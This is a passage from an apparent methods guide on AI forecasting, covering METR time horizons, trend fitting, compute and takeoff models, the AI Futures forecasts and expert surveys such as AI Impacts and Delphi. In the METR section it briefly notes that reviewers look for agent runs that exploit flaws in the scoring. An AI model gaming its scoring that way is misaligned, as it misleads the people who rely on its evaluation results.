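A major finding is one that would change a scenario or a recommendation. A second source counts only if different people collected the evidence, so ten news stories about one company announcement are still a single grade C source. A developer's result moves up to grade A once outsiders have repeated it with an open method and data. Some true claims get low grades under this scale, especially claims about unreleased models, which only the developer can test. The team can still build a scenario around such a claim, as long as readers can see that the company is its only source.

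### Fixing the cut-off date

New AI results appear every week, and a team that keeps adding them will never finish. It should fix a date in advance and print it in the report. For the ministry, which has to decide by the end of 2027, the rule might be:

The study uses evidence published up to 30 June 2027. If a test result for an AI model is more than six months old on that date, the team must recheck it before using it. The team enters later items in a dated log. It reopens the scan only if a logged item contradicts a scenario assumption, and the report then states what changed and when.

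The six-month limit applies to claims about what the best models can do. A finding about how long ministries take to change a law stays valid for much longer. Records also need the data's collection date, because a document from May 2027 may describe tests from 2025.

The log is for events like DeepSeek's release, which came after CFG's main feedback sessions. Without a rule for handling such news, a team under pressure may ignore it or rewrite everything to fit it.

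### Checking a finished scan

One simple way to test a scan without repeating it is to count where its signals came from. If 30 out of 40 trace back to three Californian AI companies and the people who write about them, the scan mainly shows what that community talks about. Zable and Verhulst deliberately recruited from several continents and many kinds of institution, but their participants were all senior people who work with data governance. Their seven signals include the rising cost of data infrastructure and the need for better incentives to share data. AI developers, or people whose data AI companies use, would probably have produced a different list. Zable and Verhulst concede that the results reflect who took part.

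A missing record of rejected items is a worse fault, because readers can't tell whether the team considered a development and dismissed it or never saw it. Zable and Verhulst set aside items that reflected only one institution's circumstances. This makes sense in a search for system-wide changes, but the first sighting of something new often comes from a single place. If a team keeps its rejects with a one-line reason for each, a reviewer can rate 20 of them again, and the next scan can start by checking whether any have grown.

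Some lists of signals never change the scenarios. The team can check for this by asking which scenario would read differently without the scan. Nhokovedzo argues in the Journal of Futures Studies that scanning is of limited use for building scenarios, since it tends to produce "business as usual" futures by extending observed trends. This danger is greater when scanners record only how fast something is growing, and smaller when each record names an assumption that the signal challenges, as in the Taiwanese case. The method in the OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* adds steps between scanning and building scenarios. The team traces consequences with futures wheels, examines how risks affect one another, and places them in several contrasting "Risk-Worlds".

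## Measuring trends and building forecasting models

A scan can show that something is changing, but clients usually also want to know when the change will reach a level that matters to them. To estimate this, a team needs repeated measurements on one scale and a way to extend them into the future. It can fit a line to past values or build a causal model, which calculates future values from their drivers, such as spending on computers. AI forecasters rely heavily on METR's time horizons for both methods.

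### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. METR keeps a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to complete the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. An AI agent (a model equipped with software tools) then attempts each task several times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

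As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the next step is to fit a logistic curve to each model's results, using the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *b* is 1, the agent succeeds on a quarter of the tasks that are three times as long as its horizon.

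The 50 per cent success rate is an average over tasks that differ a good deal. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who were new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knows the project would probably be faster, so a horizon of eight hours does not mean a model can do a day of an employee's work.

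### Fitting the line

Suppose a quantity doubles at regular intervals. On an ordinary chart, the early values lie almost flat along the bottom and the last few shoot upwards. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling takes up the same height, so the points form a straight line:

log₂ *h* = *a* + *d*/*D*

In this equation *d* is the number of days since the start, *a* is the starting level and *D* is the doubling time. Rearranging it gives the time needed to reach a target:

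days to target = doubling time × log₂(target / present value)

In a table from January 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. A 40-hour task takes 2,400 minutes, which is 7.5 times as long, so the horizon has to double 2.91 times (log₂ 7.5) to reach it. How long that is forecast to take depends on where the fitted series begins.

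| Start of series | Doubling time (days) | Growth per year | Days to 40 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | 3.6-fold | 571 | June 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 | 6.9-fold | 381 | December 2026 |
| 2024 | 89 | 17-fold | 259 | August 2026 |

Changing only the start date moves the forecast by ten months. A long series contains more models, so one unusual result has less influence, but using one assumes that progress had much the same causes in 2019 as in 2025. A short series better reflects present conditions but has fewer data points. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* reports that METR's first suggestion of a speed-up in 2024 relied on only six data points. The same article predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on computation. A team should choose its start date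 for a reason like this, write the reason down before calculating the target date, and report the results for other start dates too.

The next measurement supported the short series. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours even after METR lowered its estimates in March. The slowest of the three lines would have reached that level in July and the fastest in March. A METR staff member described a similar surprise in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The 2019–2025 trend had implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026, and forecasts based on it seemed much too conservative a month later. Still, one model is weak evidence when the margins of error are so wide. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

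Changes to the test can also look like changes in AI. For the January table, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57 and 35 per cent, while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It could see the effect because it had run 14 models on both versions of the test. Anyone who joins an old series to a new one needs results from some models on both.

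METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on 3 March 2026, so the January table is out of date. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent, which would add between 29 and 63 days to the dates above. The growth rates have changed less. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, based on METR's results file as of September 2026.

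### Why the measurements stopped at 16 hours

On 8 May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above that level were unreliable. The horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a logistic curve, which requires enough long tasks that the model fails. The suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Once a model solves most of these, a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimate a lot.

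The human timing data were weak too, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. Better data are expensive, since one attempt at a 40-hour task takes a professional a full working week and may fail. So when the fastest line reached 40 hours in August 2026, METR could not tell from its test whether the forecast was right.

METR has since extended the test with new evaluations, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models did worse at tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked the models to design new AI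 evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

Errors in the human times have a limited effect on the forecasts. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the trend line on a logarithmic chart moves up or down but keeps its slope. The slope would change if the errors grew with task length, which could have happened if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

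The scale itself may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through this range between GPT-4, at about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, so part of their rapid growth in those years may come from the scale. This matters less for the step from 320 minutes to 40 hours, because Fithian found that outside that range difficulty rose by nearly the same amount with each doubling, although few tasks were long enough to test this.

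### Why benchmarks make poor long series

Most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) report the percentage of correct answers, which cannot keep doubling because it cannot exceed 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, scores rose from about 8 per cent for OpenAI's o1 to 37 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro by January 2026, so they cannot double twice more. Near the top of the scale, a better model can gain only a point or two, and some of the remaining questions may have wrong answer keys. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86 per cent in 2023. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, so the test is little help in comparing them.

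Contamination occurs when test questions get into a model's training data. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed one answer option from MMLU questions and asked GPT-4 to supply it. The model did so correctly 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that its training data contained many of the questions. Contamination distorts a trend even if it affects all current models equally, because questions have more time to spread online as a test gets older. Scores can then rise from year to year without any gain in ability.

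Even a secret test may not measure what its name suggests. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems rather than memory. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored roughly 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version. Sarma and colleagues could not tell whether models had become better at abstract reasoning or only at this type of puzzle.

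Researchers can judge a benchmark by comparing its results with performance on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports estimated success rates for AI agents on the company's research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data like these to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice.

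He is right that the real horizon is far below the 16 hours on METR's chart, since agents succeed less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. His claim that it is also growing much more slowly is less certain. That claim refers to growth between June and October in the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time. At a success rate of about 25 per cent, the task length more than doubled in the seven months from March to October, since the October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents had done on tasks half as long. All these figures are OpenAI's own estimates, and the mix of tasks that staff hand to agents may have changed.

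Funding can also compromise a benchmark. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results on the test. Access does not prove that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, but outsiders could no longer rule it out from the score alone. In another case that Sarma and colleagues describe, Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public chatbot ranking but released a substantially different model to users. A foresight team should therefore record who paid for a test, who has seen the answers and which version of a model was tested.

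### Models based on computing power

A fitted line contains no causes, so it cannot show what would happen if investment fell or if AI began to do AI research. Causal models try to answer such questions. The most influential early one was Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020. Its inputs were the amount of computation needed to train a transformative AI system, the future price of computation, the money a developer would spend, and the rate at which better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Its central condition can be written as:

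spending / price per operation ≥ operations required

In Cotra's model, transformative AI becomes possible in the first year when a developer can afford the computation needed to train it. Cotra did not know how many operations the training would require, so she spread her probability over the wide range of values that her comparisons with brains and evolution suggested. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the total probability she assigned to the values a developer could afford by that year. The median was about 2050. Later analysts who updated the figures for spending and algorithms got dates around 2030.

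The model's most important assumption is that a system trained with brain-like amounts of computation would have human-like abilities. Sarma and colleagues point out that the model simply assumes this. Estimates of the brain's computation also differ by orders of magnitude. If affordable computation grows fivefold a year, a requirement 1,000 times higher pushes the forecast date back by a little over four years. If it grows by 50 per cent a year, the delay is 17 years.

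Tom Davidson's takeoff model of 2023 added a feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Its inputs include the rate at which AI can replace human researchers, the fall in hardware costs and the gains in training efficiency. Its main output is a range of estimates for how quickly AI would go from human level to far above it. A much simplified version of the loop is:

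growth rate of *S* = *k* × *R* / *S*^β

*S* is the quality of the software, *R* is the combined research effort of humans and AI, *k* is a constant, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Suppose AI does all the research and *R* rises in proportion to *S*. If β is below 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If β is above 1, progress slows even though the AI researchers keep getting better.

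Davidson found that, under a wide range of assumptions, AI could go from slightly speeding up research to replacing human researchers within a few years. The results depend mostly on how fast AI takes over research tasks and what share of them it eventually takes over. If the tasks must be done one after another and AI does 80 per cent of them instantly, humans still take as long as before on the other 20 per cent, so research becomes at most five times as fast. If AI does 99 per cent, research becomes at most a hundred times as fast.

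### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

In April 2025 Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting organisation FutureSearch published the timelines forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*, a narrative of very rapid AI progress. One of its methods extended METR's trend until AI could do the work of the best programmers. In some of the simulations, the trend was superexponential, which means that each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time *D*, then *n* doublings take:

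*D* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10*D* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This total can never exceed 10*D*. With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its present length.

In June 2025, a writer using the name titotal published a detailed critique, arguing that this curve had been given little justification, that it fitted METR's past data badly, and that the starting horizon made strangely little difference to the forecast. The last objection follows from the formula. If the target is ten doublings away, the model predicts that AI will reach it in about 33 months. If today's horizon were a thousand times shorter, the target would be about 20 doublings away, but the model would add only 11 months. On an ordinary exponential trend, the extra ten doublings would add 50 months. titotal also found that parts of the code did not match the written description.

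Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, and the authors corrected the model and its description. But he defended the upward bend. He argued that an AI system able to do every task a human can do, however long, has no finite horizon, so the trend must bend upwards at some point before such a system exists. This is a reasonable argument about where the curve ends, but it gives no reason to think that the bend has already begun or that 10 per cent is the right figure.

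### The current AI Futures model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced the old forecast with a new model. It relates the time horizon to effective compute, which is the amount of training computation adjusted for better algorithms. One important milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version used METR's horizons to estimate the effective compute this would take. If the horizon doubles whenever effective compute grows by a factor *k*, the requirement is:

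effective compute required = present effective compute × *k*ⁿ, where *n* = log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

Under a superexponential trend, *k* gets smaller with each doubling. The model then simulates how fast effective compute grows as AI takes over more of the research. Repeating the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs produces a range of dates.

The horizon required for an Automated Coder is largely a matter of judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo reduced his estimate from three years of human work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a simple exponential trend with a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. The update also shortens the estimates of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo's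 median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead saw "huge weaknesses" in this method. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concedes that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and that disagreement over the superexponential trend can lead to vastly different predictions. A year earlier, titotal had attacked the assumption of a superexponential trend. Lifland and his coauthors now prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They estimate how fast uplift minus 1 doubles, since an uplift of 1 means no help. If, hypothetically, uplift were 1.5 today and an Automated Coder required 10, uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 0.5 to 9, or a little over four doublings. The new method still needs a threshold, and the uplift figures depend partly on engineers' own estimates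 of their speed.

The forecast changed sharply in November, after METR examined internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had put the chance of this below 4 per cent.

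In response, they tried several methods of estimating when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive, that is, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
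| Extending the growth in uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the automation levels that Anthropic reports | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

All the authors now expect this milestone in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share much of their data and several use Anthropic's reports about itself. METR warned that the index behind its estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also found that models could not design a useful evaluation, and choosing and designing research is a large part of the milestone.

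Another problem with the February date is that it comes from the few simulations that agreed with METR, in a model that had given such a result only a 4 per cent chance. A result this surprising is also evidence against the model. Suppose there had been a 20 per cent chance that the model was badly wrong, and that a better one would have given the observed acceleration a 50 per cent chance. The surprise then raises the chance that the model is wrong to (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.04), or about 76 per cent. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their model failed but reached no strong conclusion.

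### Who has checked the models

Sarma and colleagues complain that influential AI forecasting models usually come from one team or one person, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test other assumptions. They name Cotra's and Davidson's models as examples. Cotra's model, Biological Anchors, attracted thoughtful criticism, but most of it concerned the assumptions. Replication would also require rerunning the code, or rebuilding the model from its description, to see whether it produces the same dates. Sarma and colleagues want such checks to become routine, as they are in climate modelling, and to be done at institutions independent of the AI companies.

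The AI Futures Project has had more outside scrutiny than most. titotal's critique included a check of the code, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a simplified version of the current model that one of its researchers published. A simplified version can show which parts of the original drive its results, but it may share the same mistaken assumptions. The November forecast is harder to check. It came out five days after METR's report, with a warning that it might contain modelling errors. Other researchers can look for those errors, but they cannot check METR's estimate, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

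## Collecting expert judgement

Even the most detailed forecasting models need inputs that someone has to guess, such as the time horizon an Automated Coder would require. For other questions, such as how fast firms will reorganise their work around AI, there may be no usable model. A team then has to ask experts, and the results depend heavily on whom it asks, how it words the questions and how it combines the answers. It should make these choices before it sees any answers, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose whichever method gives the result it expected.

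### Whom to ask

Experts on one part of a question are rarely experts on the rest. A research council that wants to know whether research jobs will fall by 2032 needs AI researchers to judge what AI systems will be able to do, and labour economists or university managers to judge how employers will respond. It might also add superforecasters, generalists with very good records in forecasting competitions.

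The choice of whom to ask can change the answer a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters. When the superforecasters were told to assume that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, their figure rose to 18 per cent. Much of their doubt was apparently about whether AI would reach that level.

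AI researchers also disagree with each other. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at leading companies and universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. A sample of 25 is too small for reliable percentages, but it shows that a panel drawn only from companies or only from universities would miss part of the disagreement.

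Company staff share their employers' commercial interests. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told an interviewer that viewers should be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Academics and safety researchers have interests too, since their grants may depend on which problems seem urgent. If a team excluded everyone with an interest, it would have hardly any specialists left. It can instead record each person's employer and funding and report each group's judgements separately, so readers can see whether the result depends on one group.

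### Recruiting and the people who don't answer

Phuong's interview is part of a series by the non-profit Palisade Research, which found its interviewees through personal contacts. The organisers acknowledge that most of those who agreed had something to say, and that safety teams are over-represented. Interviews collected this way are a good source of arguments but poor evidence of what a profession thinks.

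AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, instead writes to every researcher it can reach who published at certain leading AI conferences or in one journal in a given year. This method also leaves gaps, but readers can see where they are. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest survey, says that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because these companies now publish less at such venues.

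The main question in these surveys is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Publication venues | Respondents | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
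| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

Some sources give the 2022 survey's result as 2059 because AI Impacts first reported it as 37 years away. In the last survey, 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations, and the team then removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Respondents had answered 21 months earlier, before any 2025 or 2026 model was released.

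The usual objection to these surveys is their low response rate. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) said that researchers who were unconcerned about AI risk might not have opened the survey. Arithmetic alone can't rule this out. If 15 per cent of a population answers, the other 85 per cent could all hold the opposite view, so the true median could be almost anything.

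The defence must therefore rest on indirect evidence, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* sets out for the 2023 survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that some questions were about human extinction. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few left on reaching those questions. The most convincing evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI risk, yet their median probability of human extinction or a similar loss of power was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole sample. Industry and university groups also gave medians of at least 5 per cent.

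These checks make it unlikely that the 5 per cent figure arose because worried researchers were more likely to respond. They are less informative about people who ignore all surveys about the distant future because they think such questions can't be answered.

Researchers can measure some biases. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. If their average answer differed from the men's by five percentage points, correcting for their lower response rate would move the overall average by less than 0.2 points.

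AI Impacts pays survey respondents, recently $50 each, and sends several reminders. In 2022, the response rate was 8 or 9 per cent before the reminders and about 17 per cent after them. A team with less money could telephone 50 randomly chosen non-respondents and offer them a much higher fee. If their answers resemble those of the original respondents, non-response is less of a concern. AI Impacts says it could still try paying some respondents more.

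### Wording the questions

The 69-year gap in the 2023 survey lies between HLMI, at 2047, and the full automation of labour, at 2116. Full automation means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The gap is odd, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation:

date of full automation ≤ date of HLMI

Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That would be a good reason for a delay, but both questions were about feasibility and respondents were told to ignore adoption, though some may have considered it anyway. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether respondents really expected people to have machines that do everything better and then leave them unused for generations.

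Respondents were randomly assigned to the two questions, so a difference in expertise can't explain the gap between their forecasts. The most likely cause is that the two groups had different things in mind when they answered. People asked about full automation first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may well give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. The gap was 104 years in 2022 and had fallen to 56 by December 2024, when the forecast date for full automation was 2098.

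Quoting 2047 or 2116 alone would therefore misrepresent when experts expect AI to match people at everything. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski combines the answers to both questions and recommends reporting a range. By his analysis, the experts gave a 20 per cent chance that automating all tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2048, and an 80 per cent chance by 2103.

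Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. AI Impacts asks some people for the chance of high-level machine intelligence within a fixed number of years, and others for the year in which the chance reaches a fixed level, such as 50 per cent. People tend to give later dates when the years are fixed. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years for a single definition.

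The answers about extinction show a similar inconsistency. In 2023 the median estimate was 5 per cent for extinction caused by any "future AI advances", and 10 per cent for extinction caused specifically by a human failure to control advanced AI. A specific cause can't be more probable than all causes together, but naming it makes the scenario easier to imagine.

Karger and colleagues (2023) found the largest known framing effect. They showed one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's extinction probabilities were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this only once, and that someone who believes the chance is one in a million would more naturally round it to 0 or 1 per cent than to 5. The reply is sensible, but anyone asking about very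 small probabilities should still try both percentages and "1 in X".

The definition of an event can also affect whether experts say it is far off or has already happened. The website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3 per cent said it already existed. Even if the 103 had been a random sample, the margin of error on that figure would be about eight percentage points either way.

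The easiest precaution is to test the questions on a few people first. AI Impacts asks test respondents to think aloud as they answer, which shows how they understand each term. In a larger study, researchers can also randomly split the sample in half and give each half a different wording. If the answers differ, they should report both results. If the study will be repeated, the wording has to stay the same, or readers won't know whether different answers reflect a change in opinion or in the wording.

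### Letting experts learn from one another

In a one-off survey, each expert answers alone. This is cheap and keeps the answers independent, but an expert who has misread the question or missed an important fact never finds out.

Delphi gives people a chance to correct themselves. The research council could run one like this:

1. Each expert privately estimates the change in computer science research jobs between 2026 and 2032, with reasons.
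2. The team sends everyone the median, the range of the middle half of the answers, and the reasons without names.
3. Experts revise their estimates or keep them. Those far from the median explain why.
4. The team repeats the exchange until the answers stop changing much, and reports the final spread along with the median.

Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous professor or to change one's mind. Zable and Verhulst chose open discussion for their workshops so that participants could challenge each other's claims immediately, and they list deference to high-status members among the limitations. They also kept developments that came up in both workshops, because agreement between independent experts suggests that a development is real. They acknowledge that experts can also agree because they have all read the same news.

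Convergence in a Delphi study doesn't prove that the answers are accurate. People may move towards the median because they have learned something, or because they are tired of defending an unusual view. Others drop out, as about a quarter of the experts did between the first and second rounds of the Korean study with a target year of 2045. Suppose five experts answer 2030, 2032, 2035, 2050 and 2070, and the last two quit. The median moves from 2035 to 2032 and the range shrinks from 40 years to five, although nobody has changed their mind. The team should compare rounds using only the people who answered both, and also report the earlier answers of those who left.

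The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines private estimates with group discussion. For each quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest, their best estimate, and then how confident they are that the truth lies within their range. The limits come first because people who start with a best estimate tend to set the limits too close to it. The group then sees all the answers without names, discusses why they differ and shares evidence. Each expert makes a second private estimate, and the researchers average these. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings, so the experts don't have to agree.

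Because experts choose their own level of confidence, the team has to put the ranges on a common scale. If *B* is the best estimate, *L* the lowest value and *C* the stated confidence, the lower limit at 90 per cent confidence is:

*B* − (*B* − *L*) × 90/*C*

The upper limit works the same way. Suppose an expert's best estimate is a 5 per cent fall in research jobs, and the expert is 70 per cent confident that the change will lie between a 40 per cent fall and a 10 per cent rise. The adjusted range runs from a 50 per cent fall to a rise of about 14 per cent. The method stretches the range linearly, which is only a convention, so the original answers should stay in the records.

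The protocol has done well in at least one proper test. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial in which 76 people, randomly assigned to eight groups, estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. When checked against the outcomes, the group averages were almost always more accurate than the individuals' estimates, and second estimates were more accurate than first ones. The events resolved soon and had precedents in past data. Neither is true of AGI, so the trial is better evidence for using the protocol on near-term questions, such as next year's spending on data centres.

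### When disagreement is the result

A conventional Delphi is meant to produce an estimate, and its organisers usually hope for consensus. This makes sense for a question of fact. But if the client wants to know what people would accept or oppose, pushing participants towards the median destroys that information.

The median answer to a survey can hide disagreement among experts. The 2024 AI Impacts survey asked researchers which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. The median answer is therefore the current pace, even though the fewest respondents chose it. A government that announced it as the expert consensus would misrepresent the views of about two thirds of the respondents.

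Murray Turoff developed the policy Delphi around 1970 to draw out the strongest arguments for each opposing position on an issue.

| | Delphi seeking consensus | Policy Delphi |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | When will AI be able to do this job? | Should the state pay for fewer doctoral places? |
| Participants | People who know the subject | Specialists, opponents and people affected |
| What they rate | Dates, quantities or probabilities | Desirability, feasibility and importance of each option |
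| Feedback between rounds | The median, the spread and reasons | The strongest argument for each position |
| When to stop | Estimates are stable | No new positions or arguments appear |
| Result | An estimate with its spread | A map of who disagrees about what, and why |

Rating a proposal's feasibility and desirability separately helps to show what panellists disagree about. Suppose a research council proposes moving money from doctoral places to shorter courses. If employers and universities both think this is feasible but rate its desirability very differently, more evidence about AI won't settle their disagreement. If they agree that the move would be desirable once research jobs fell, but disagree about whether jobs will fall, a forecast could help. The team should report the full distribution of ratings, because an average of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 can mean that everyone gave a 3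 or that half the panel gave a 1 and the other half a 5.

A policy Delphi is a poor source of probabilities. The research team chooses participants for their different positions, so the proportion who hold each view mostly reflects whom the team invited.

### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts put the chance of an event at 5, 20 and 60 per cent. There are three common ways to combine them.

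The mean is (5 + 20 + 60)/3, or about 28 per cent. It is defensible if the team thinks one expert has the right picture but cannot tell which, since each expert then deserves a third of the weight. The mean also keeps a minority's warning visible, which matters when the event would be a disaster.

The median is 20 per cent. It is a good choice if some answers may be mistakes, jokes or attempts to influence the result, because an extreme answer has no more effect than a moderate one on the same side. The drawback is that the median would be the same if the expert who said 60 had said 99.

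The third method takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds, where odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds here are 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. The cube root of their product is about 0.27, which converts back to a probability of 0.27/1.27, or 21 per cent. This method suits experts who are all competent and whose answers differ because each makes errors of judgement in either direction. It treats a move from 1 to 2 per cent as a big change, which is right when small probabilities matter. But it gives great weight to anyone who is nearly certain. If a fourth expert says 0.01 per cent, the mean falls to 21 per cent and the median to 12.5 per cent, while the geometric mean of odds gives less than 4 per cent. An answer of exactly zero would bring the result to zero, whatever the other experts said.

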